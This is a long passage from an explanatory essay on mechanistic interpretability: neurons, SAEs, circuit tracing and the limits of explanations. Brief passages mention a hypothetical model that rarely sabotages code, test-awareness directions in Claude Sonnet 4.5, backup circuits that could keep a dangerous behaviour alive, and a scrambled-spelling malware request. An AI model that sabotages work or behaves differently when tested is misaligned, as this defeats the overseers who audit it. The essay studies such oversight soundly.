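*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the Clock and Pizza methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Both papers may be right, because two programs can share a strategy and still differ line by line. These differences matter to someone who wants to predict a network's behavior in detail. For example, someone who mistook a Pizza network for a Clock would wrongly predict that it is equally confident about 75 + 75 and 100 + 50. The existence of both methods is mainly evidence against reverse engineering one network and assuming that the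 next works the same way. It is weaker evidence against program-like structure, because the Pizza method can also be described in half a page.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

The evidence for a tidy algorithm is weaker in language models, which learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find the parts of several models, including Llama 3, that matter for short sums. They then examined single neurons in those parts and found that many of the important ones followed a simple rule, raising the scores of certain answers when the numbers fit a certain pattern.

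For 226 − 68, one neuron might favour answers from 150 to 180, another answers that end in 8, and a third answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three rules. None of the neurons performs the subtraction. Each adds to the scores of the answers it favours, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. The group calls this a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum, the models did worse on that sum than when they disabled other neurons. The same mechanism was already the main source of correct answers early in training.

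Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave a different description in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They examined three models, including some the other group had studied, and found that the models store numbers along a helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily in one direction. They propose that the models add by combining two helices, much as the Clock combines angles.

The two descriptions are fairly easy to reconcile. If a neuron's activation rises and falls with a period of ten, peaking at 8, 18 and 28, one researcher can describe it as a wave and another as a rule for numbers that end in 8. Whether a model contains an algorithm or a collection of rules may therefore depend partly on whether someone finds the coordinates in which the rules fit together.

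Even if no such coordinates exist, a person could write a bag of heuristics as code, in a long list of "if" statements that are each easy to read. But no statement limits what the others do, so to predict whether the model will get a new sum right, a reader has to consider all the rules that apply to that sum.

### A skull drawn by two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make a more general case for disorder in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They studied networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. The activations of any neuron across all the points therefore also form a picture, so a researcher can see what every part of the network contributes.

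Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they liked and software produced variations on the networks behind them. After many rounds, one line of networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a conventional network to draw the same skull. The two final pictures were almost the same, but the networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, the pictures produced by individual neurons showed recognisable aspects of the skull, and changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth. The trained network's neurons produced irregular patchworks, and changing its weights mostly distorted the skull.

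The group calls the second kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores what could be a single fact, such as the skull's symmetry, in disconnected pieces. It is entangled because one weight affects several unrelated things. The group hypothesises that gradient descent tends to produce such representations in large models too.

The experiment shows that gradient descent can miss a tidy solution even when one exists. It is limited evidence about language models, because the network was trained to reproduce only one picture and nothing rewarded it for drawing a skull with an open mouth. The modulo-113 network had to answer questions it had not seen, and its weights became orderly as it learned to do so. A language model is trained on an enormous variety of text, which should favour reusable parts, at least for common tasks. For things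 that appeared only a few times in training, its weights may be more like those of the skull network.

### Turning networks into code

If networks contain programs, software should be able to extract them. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a tool built to do this. It works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a short list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

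MIPS first trains the smallest network it can for the task, then examines the network's hidden states as it runs. The hidden states can take any values, but in many of the networks they form tight clusters arranged like points on a grid. MIPS labels these points with whole numbers, records in a table which state follows each combination of state and input, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. It then writes the formula as Python code.

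Adding two binary numbers shows why this can work. Starting from the right, the network only has to store the carry, which is 0 or 1, so two clusters are enough. With r as the carry and x and y as the next two digits, the table has eight rows. The digit to write is the remainder when x + y + r is divided by 2, and the new carry is 1 whenever x + y + r is at least 2.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, which had to write the programs directly, solved 30 but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved, and neither solved the remaining 19. The 32 programs MIPS produced are about the best evidence one could want that the networks they came from contained programs. But every task was algorithmic, the networks were tiny, and MIPS still failed on almost half the tasks.

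More recent work studies transformers rather than recurrent networks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble what transformer layers can do. The method rewrites a small transformer as a RASP program that behaves identically, then intervenes on its parts to find a much smaller program that still does the task. It often recovered simple, readable programs from transformers that could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on.

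*Weights to Code* (2026) instead changes the network. Its "Discrete Transformer" restricts attention layers to moving information and MLP layers to arithmetic, which makes the program easier to extract. The paper gives superposition as the main reason programs are hard to extract from ordinary transformers.

The comparison with compiled software is exact for Tracr, a tool that compiles human-written programs into transformer weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the programs from the weights. It recovered more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of its outputs did the same job as the original. Compiled weights are far more regular than trained ones, though, so these figures are weak evidence of how well decompilation would work on language models.

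None of these tools turns a model that writes ordinary text into code. For such models, researchers can get something closer to a wiring diagram. Arora and colleagues, for instance, have an automatic procedure that traces which neurons cause a particular output. Whether people can understand the diagram depends on whether the individual neurons mean anything.

### The neuron that detected cats and cars

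In the earliest detailed studies, researchers were optimistic that individual neurons could be understood. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described the connections in the image classifier InceptionV1 as meaningful algorithms. It showed how the network detects a car by combining detectors for wheels and windows, and it identified circuits for simple logical operations such as AND and OR. But one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. Researchers later found more such neurons in language models. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to SAEs.

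Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 paper and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks this was largely a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata instead proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern networks are readable as they are.

In the essay, Cammarata looked again at images that activate the cat-and-car neuron, searching for one thing they might share, and almost at once saw a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen from an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a fox's face activates it but a dobermann's doesn't.

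The pool table and the bullet train are better evidence for the V-shape explanation than the cats and cars, because they show that it covers objects that "cats and cars" would not. With enough imagination, people can find something in common between almost any two pictures. But the V shape is only part of the explanation. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as the common feature.

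Cammarata has a similar reply to the 2020 paper's example of superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a group of dog neurons. Researchers concluded that the network had stored the car signal there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now rejects this interpretation, saying that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

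InceptionV1's last layer had seemed even worse, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture and trained new versions with later improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. In those versions, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks used broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. Larger networks split these categories into particular cars. This is some of the essay's best evidence, because superposition predicts that networks with too few neurons should combine unrelated things more often.

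### How a neuron gets several meanings

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron first detects one thing, then related things, then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

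Another neuron seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of text. It responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's explanation that the addresses contained "pr" words once decoded, and that the Bengali fitted the same pattern in translation. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had made a related point about a neuron that tracks entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The examples it responds to would look unrelated to someone who didn't have the concept of entropy.

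That post also explains why a neuron with several meanings is not proof of superposition, which requires more features than neurons. Superposition makes some of these mixed neurons inevitable, but they have other causes too. Suppose a network has two features, f and g, and two neurons that store f + g and f − g. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are as many neurons as features, and adding or subtracting their values recovers each feature exactly.

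*Signal in the Noise* (2026) provides evidence that fits neither side perfectly. It found that some features that seem unrelated interfere with one another inside a model. The interference patterns shared by two small models also predicted how to shift the behaviour of larger models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. Purely arbitrary packing should not carry over between models, so the packing must have some order. But the interference exists, and someone could use it to manipulate a model, so it would be wrong to assume that every mixture of features has a common meaning that observers have missed.

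Reverse engineering also requires knowing what a neuron does now, as well as how it came about. Recursive generalization explains why "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron, but anyone trying to understand the trained network still has to know both meanings and work out which one applies.

### Counting the readable neurons

The essay's most widely repeated number comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights, which found that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Counting the two sides separately raises the 90% figure somewhat, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

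In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 5,200 (1.7%) of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using newer AI tools on a random sample of 500 neurons, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of them.

| Year | Model | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that passed an automatic test of their written explanations, by its most generous measure | 1.7% |
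| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons in a sample of 500 with one main meaning | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | roughly 90% |

thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like, and the change of model is only part of the reason. Even for the same model, the two figures answer different questions. In 2023 a neuron passed only if a language model could use its written explanation to predict its activations well. A neuron can have one main meaning and fail that test, because the explanation is poor or because the weaker activations don't follow the main meaning. Some of the increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, and some of it comes from an easier criterion. To separate the two, someone would have to score the same neurons by both standards. Sampling error hardly matters here, since with 500 neurons it is only about four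 percentage points either way.

Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how weak an activation a researcher includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An automatic tool assigned this neuron unrelated functions as well, because it used only the text before each activation and missed that the neuron was often just detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata considers the exact score unimportant and included one because early readers felt lost without it.

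IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. This is a fair objection to the 90% figure. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that a neuron's meanings are usually few and related, which matters most to someone who has to read them.

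Other reactions varied widely. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Another observer, whom thezvi quotes, noticed that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, mostly called it fine.

### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put less weight on whether a neuron's examples seem related and more on what the neuron does within circuits. They traced which earlier parts drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model they studied, had either one mode or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They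 accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron studied, and the group tested how predictive the descriptions were. Given a description, a language model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the hardest test, the group replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage caused by switching the neuron off, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could undo.

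These are much better tests than asking whether a few examples look alike. The 95% figure is the least impressive result, because random text makes an easy comparison. Text that activates a neuron for the Titanic is easy to tell apart from text about cookery or football, but much harder to tell apart from text that activates a neuron for shipwrecks. The 73% figure is more informative, and shows that a good description still misses part of what a neuron does, even on the text that activates it most.

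### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came to a similar conclusion from the other end. Their work, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looks at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as at what activates it. When a neuron in an MLP layer has activation a, it changes the list of numbers h that the layers pass along according to

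h → h + a·w

where w is a fixed vector. Whatever activates the neuron, it can only push in the direction of w or directly away from it.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look like a strange mixture of computer security and religion, and the automatic description of them doesn't mention John. But in both cases its output makes the model more likely to write "John". This is one of the closest matches to a software function in an ordinary language model, because two unrelated parts of the computation use the same small operation.

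Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so researchers don't need a new dictionary for each layer. In Olah's terms, a variable keeps the same address as the program runs. Shone and Dunlap's companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do, which suggests that the meanings people read from them have real effects.

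Facts were more spread out. To make a model get a fact wrong, the researchers usually had to change many neurons. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a person could interpret them, but the model didn't store the fact in a single place that could be edited like a database entry.

The 1% figure isn't directly comparable to Cammarata's 90%, because it concerns what a neuron adds at one moment, while Cammarata's concerns everything that makes a neuron active. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) had earlier suggested that the answer also depends on the layer. The study trained probes that could use only a limited number of neurons, sometimes just one. In early layers, models represented many features by combinations of neurons, whereas middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to particular features.

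### Many weak signals

All this evidence is strongest for highly active neurons, but much of a network's activity is weak. A thousand contributions of 0.01 in the same direction, each too small to attract attention on its own, add up to 10, which is more than a single contribution of 5.

In 2022 Anthropic tried a new activation function, SoLU, which was meant to discourage superposition. It made neurons easier to interpret, but it also made models perform worse until the team added an extra step. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes the team's suspicion that this step restored performance partly by letting superposition back in through the smaller activations. If so, the neurons looked easier to interpret because superposition had moved to activations that people weren't examining.

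Tigges and colleagues tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%, so by this measure the weak activations matter, but not much.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models and asked how many neurons each could lose before its loss rose by the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

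The same post argues that the original result was somewhat overstated. One expert in the model is always active, and Goodfire had left it untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the models had already sorted the tokens before they reached those neurons. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this was true of Goodfire's model, and gave a reason to think it might not be.

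Both sides' figures are compatible. Cammarata may well be right that individual neurons become easier to read as models grow, while the number of neurons a person has to read for one token goes up. At ten words per neuron, descriptions of 286,000 neurons would fill about 30 novels, and the next token would require a partly different set of neurons.

### From readable parts to a readable program

Cammarata responds to the problem of size by arguing that each neuron people explain limits what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword. Understanding a whole network might therefore be easier than picking out the parts responsible for something as vague as deception. Cammarata also suggests that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls this highly speculative. It would also require AI systems to do nearly all the reading.

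The modulo-113 network is a useful check on the argument because people know its program. About 85% of its neurons follow a single frequency, so by a reasonable standard each of them has a single role. That share is close to Cammarata's 90% for Qwen3-32B. But a list of those roles would not by itself reveal the rotation, which the neurons produce in combination.

Variables in larger models also seem to spread over several neurons. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes models that represent the days of the week as a loop in activation space, and the years of history as a smooth curve. A position on a loop takes at least two numbers, so no single neuron holds the variable "day of the week". Cammarata's essay, from the same company, is compatible with this, since each neuron might respond to one part of a loop. But a person who named only the neurons would then have names for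 the parts of the loop, but not for the variable they represent together.

Nanda's other objection also concerns combinations. In a deliberately absurd example, Nanda suggests that a neuron that detects pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. In a program with narrow interfaces, an engineer could rule this out by checking which parts of the program read both values. In a transformer, every later layer can read both, and nothing that Cammarata, Shone and Dunlap, or Tigges and colleagues found restricts this. The best evidence for narrow interfaces still comes from networks that researchers trained to have them, such as the sparse models of Gao and colleagues.

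testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that the original reason for comparing this work to decompiling software was to explain unexpected behaviour, and perhaps to anticipate problems in models that nobody had built yet. Readable neurons help with the first of these. An investigator who knows what the active neurons usually mean has a much better starting point than one who has only numbers. For the second, the investigator would need to know what the neurons will do together on inputs that nobody has tried, and that is the part of a program that a list of variables leaves out.

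The evidence from 2026 mostly supports levels (b) and (c) on the scale from strong to weak. Trained networks, including large ones, appear to have many more readable variables than researchers believed in 2023, and a few operations that different parts of the computation reuse. Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks quite often contain a whole program that software can extract. Nobody has yet shown that the readable parts of a large language model fit together into a whole program, and the work on arithmetic suggests that for some tasks the most accurate program would be a very long list of rules.

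## What an incomplete description can be trusted for

Researchers can name many of a large model's variables without knowing how they fit together. Before relying on such an incomplete description, people need to know whether the part it explains is right and what is in the residual, which is the behaviour or activity it doesn't explain.

The size of the residual is a poor guide to its importance. Most measures of coverage are averages over ordinary text, so rare inputs barely affect them. Suppose a model sabotages the code it writes on one prompt in a million. A description that is wrong only on those prompts is 99.9999% accurate, but it misses the one behavior a safety team was looking for. A large residual can also be harmless. The directions that Anthropic suppressed in Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained very little of the model, yet they were enough to cast doubt on a test score.

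### Two ways of measuring coverage

The usual score for an SAE is the "loss recovered". Researchers run the model three times: normally, with one layer's activations replaced by the SAE's version of them, and with those activations set to zero. If the three losses are L, L(SAE) and L(zero), the score is

(L(zero) − L(SAE)) / (L(zero) − L)

Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.3 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations, and 11 when those activations are set to zero. The SAE recovers (11 − 3.3) / (11 − 3.0), or 96%, of the loss. It seems nearly complete mainly because zeroing the whole layer raises the loss so much.

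A stricter method converts the loss into training compute. Loss falls predictably as compute increases, so each loss corresponds to a certain amount of compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute, a 10% higher loss corresponds to dividing the compute by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. The SAE that recovers 96% of the loss therefore leaves a model about as good as one trained with 15% of the original compute.

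OpenAI made this conversion in 2024 for an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4's activations. When the SAE's version of the activations replaced the real ones, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the example shows how much ability a model can lose from a seemingly small error.

Both measures are still averages, and a description can get the common cases right while leaving out most of the network. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the small part of a network that best reproduces its full output. They found that a small part, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the most likely next tokens. Someone who checked only the most likely token could therefore think an explanation was nearly complete when it covered few of the model's less likely outputs.

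According to the forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, recent improvements in SAEs have made their features more interpretable but have brought no progress in understanding the error term, which might even be irreducible.

### Circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic included the residual as a separate part of the explanation. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. They could then replace the MLP layers with the transcoder to get a "replacement model" made of more readable parts.

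Researchers trained a transcoder with 10 million features on a small 18-layer language model. The replacement model built with it had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were moderately hard: the original got them right, but with less than 80% confidence.

That is too low for the replacement to stand in for the original. For each prompt they study, the researchers measure the difference between the predicted and the real MLP outputs and add it back as "error nodes". They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Software then draws an attribution graph, which shows how strongly tokens, features and error nodes influence the features and the answer. Nothing in the graph leads into the error nodes,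 so nobody can trace where their content came from.

The group scores a graph in two ways. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than errors. One example graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Leaving out minor nodes makes a graph easier to read but less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while a graph of 55 nodes scored 0.70.

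A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One success concerned a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin", and that it also used a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This result is much better evidence than the graph alone, because the corrected model is built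 to match the original's answer.

The residual can matter most on unusual text. In one prompt, someone used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. The transcoder was trained on little text like this and probably predicted the model's activity badly. Attackers often write unusual text on purpose, so the average share that graphs explain on ordinary text is a poor guide to how much of an attack they will explain.

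Other gaps don't appear as error nodes. When asked which year the Second World War ended, the model picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature marking B as correct, but not to whatever identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on the attention patterns the researchers had copied. The graphs also omit inactive features. Recognising a familiar name suppresses Haiku's "can't answer" features. The model may invent a fact because these features stayed off, and a graph of active features won't show that. A graph can have a high completeness score and still have both kinds of gap.

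The graphs also become less reliable as researchers follow an effect through more layers. When Ameisen and colleagues changed some of the activity, the effects one layer later were reasonably close to the predictions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). Over more layers, the discrepancies compounded substantially.

### Parts that take over from one another

An explanation of part of a network may be wrong even about that part. For instance, ablation can be misleading because of self-repair. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how backup attention heads contribute more when researchers ablate important ones.

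Suppose a head normally adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and backup heads add 2 points when that head is removed. Removing the head then lowers the score by only 1 point, so it seems a third as important as it is. If the backups add the full 3 points, the head seems to do nothing.

The same paper describes a related problem with activation patching. Researchers can put activity from a corrupted run into a normal one to see whether the answer gets worse ("noising"), or put normal activity into a corrupted run to see whether the answer recovers ("denoising"). If either of two parallel parts is enough for the right answer, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the answer needs both of two parts in a chain, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Someone who patches in only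 one direction can therefore miss parts of the circuit without knowing it.

This problem also occurs in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work on Llama-2 7B that found several circuits writing the answer in parallel while the model reasoned step by step. A developer who disabled one of them and saw no change might wrongly conclude that it had no role in the answer. Similarly, switching off the part of a network that normally produces a dangerous behaviour doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is gone, because a backup part may still be able to produce it.

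### Several explanations of the same network

Méloux and colleagues wanted to know how many explanations of a network can pass the field's tests, so they used networks small enough to check every candidate. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answer on every test input when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then tried to describe each circuit as a combination of simple logical operations. On average, about 536 descriptions were consistent with a circuit's activations, for a total of 45,543.

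There can be so many accounts of the same network because even a single neuron can be read in more than one way. If a neuron's activation is the sum of the two binary inputs, it takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It can be read as computing OR if everything above 0.5 counts as "on", or AND if the threshold is 1.5. Both readings fit the neuron's activity perfectly, and each can belong to a different account of how the network computes XOR.

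The group also worked in the other direction, writing down an algorithm and then searching the network for its variables. To test a match, they changed a variable in the algorithm and the corresponding activity in the network, then checked whether both gave the same answer. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, together matching the network in 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which learn many tasks, have fewer descriptions for each. But the group found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros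 from ones.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested language models from three families on questions in ordinary language. For each group of neurons that seemed to explain an answer, the study tried every subset. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is more encouraging than the XOR result, but the search covered only neurons that researchers had already selected.

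Repeating an analysis with slightly different data or settings can also produce a very different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that this happens because a component's measured effect varies a lot from one input to the next and standard methods amplify that variation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that even rewording the prompts can change the circuit, and proposes a way to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the examples change.

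These differences matter less if the circuits do the same thing in different parts of the network, as the title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers who report a circuit should therefore at least say how much of it remains when the prompts and settings change.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and nobody has to choose between them. Someone who only wants to predict a network's answers can likewise use any explanation that predicts them well. The choice matters to someone who wants to edit the network, because the explanations identify different neurons to change. It also matters for new kinds of input,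 where explanations whose predictions matched on all the test data may make different predictions.

### Tests that untrained networks can pass

Matching an algorithm to a network has a more serious weakness. Researchers use a mathematical map to translate between the two. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, and passes the causal tests perfectly.

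The proof has five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every input must produce different activations at every layer, so that no information is lost. Every layer must be able to produce every possible answer. The network also needs enough neurons, arranged in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, and it must solve the task.

Because the activations contain enough information to recover the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover it, compute what the algorithm would answer, and produce activations that make the network give that answer. The test then gives a perfect score even if the network never used the algorithm.

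The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used sentences like the ones about Mary and John, in which a model has to choose who receives something. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Copying its value from a sentence with the opposite order should switch the answer to the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested whether copying the corresponding activity in a language model had the same effect.

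With a flexible map, the match was perfect on new sentences even for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The flexible map also worked for trained models too small to do the task. With linear maps, which can only rotate and reflect the activations, the match became close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model's performance did. The linear test is therefore much more informative, but it assumes that the network stores its variables in a linear form, and networks seem to store some variables in other ways.

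Random networks are a useful control for SAEs too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature, then used the description to judge which words activated it. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the researchers used the original trained model but gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

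The result makes sense because text is orderly, and a random network preserves much of that order. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if those features represented more abstract things.

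The study shows that a high average score for readable descriptions isn't evidence that researchers have found something the model learned. To provide that evidence, they have to compare the score with one from a random network, or show that changing the features changes the model's behaviour in the predicted way. The study doesn't show that SAE features in trained models are meaningless.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

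All the tests so far use a sample of inputs. Jason Gross and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for guarantees that cover every input. Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but the calculation is very long. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of that calculation. An explanation is therefore good to the extent that it shortens the proof while keeping the guaranteed accuracy close to the real accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this test works however people arrived at the explanation.

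The group trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and on average the networks were right 99.92% of the time. The explanation is that each network's single attention head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, whatever order the numbers come in, and copies what it attends to into the answer.

There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, but part of the explanation lets the group check far fewer. The head produces a weighted average of what it reads, so if the network is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and have to assume the worst possible value for anything they leave unexplained.

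| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | about 1 billion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of the errors | about 2 million | 34.9% | about 8,000 |

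The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. This is strong evidence that the explanation describes the real network. The third proof is 16 times shorter than the second but guarantees much less, because the parts of the network that the explanation treats as negligible are small but not zero. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

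The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. If an explanation of a network with 100 parts is off by 1% for each part, and the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and the total is typically around 10%. A proof can't assume that they cancel unless someone can show why, so it has to allow for 100%. Gross and colleagues ran into this when they simplified three of their network's matrices separately. The worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why a network's errors cancel.

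Unlike other partial accounts, compact proofs put a firm limit on the residual's effect. But so far the method works on one-layer networks without MLP layers, and the group says the proofs produced no qualitatively new insights. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% still allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker who can choose the input may need only one.

### Estimating accuracy without examples

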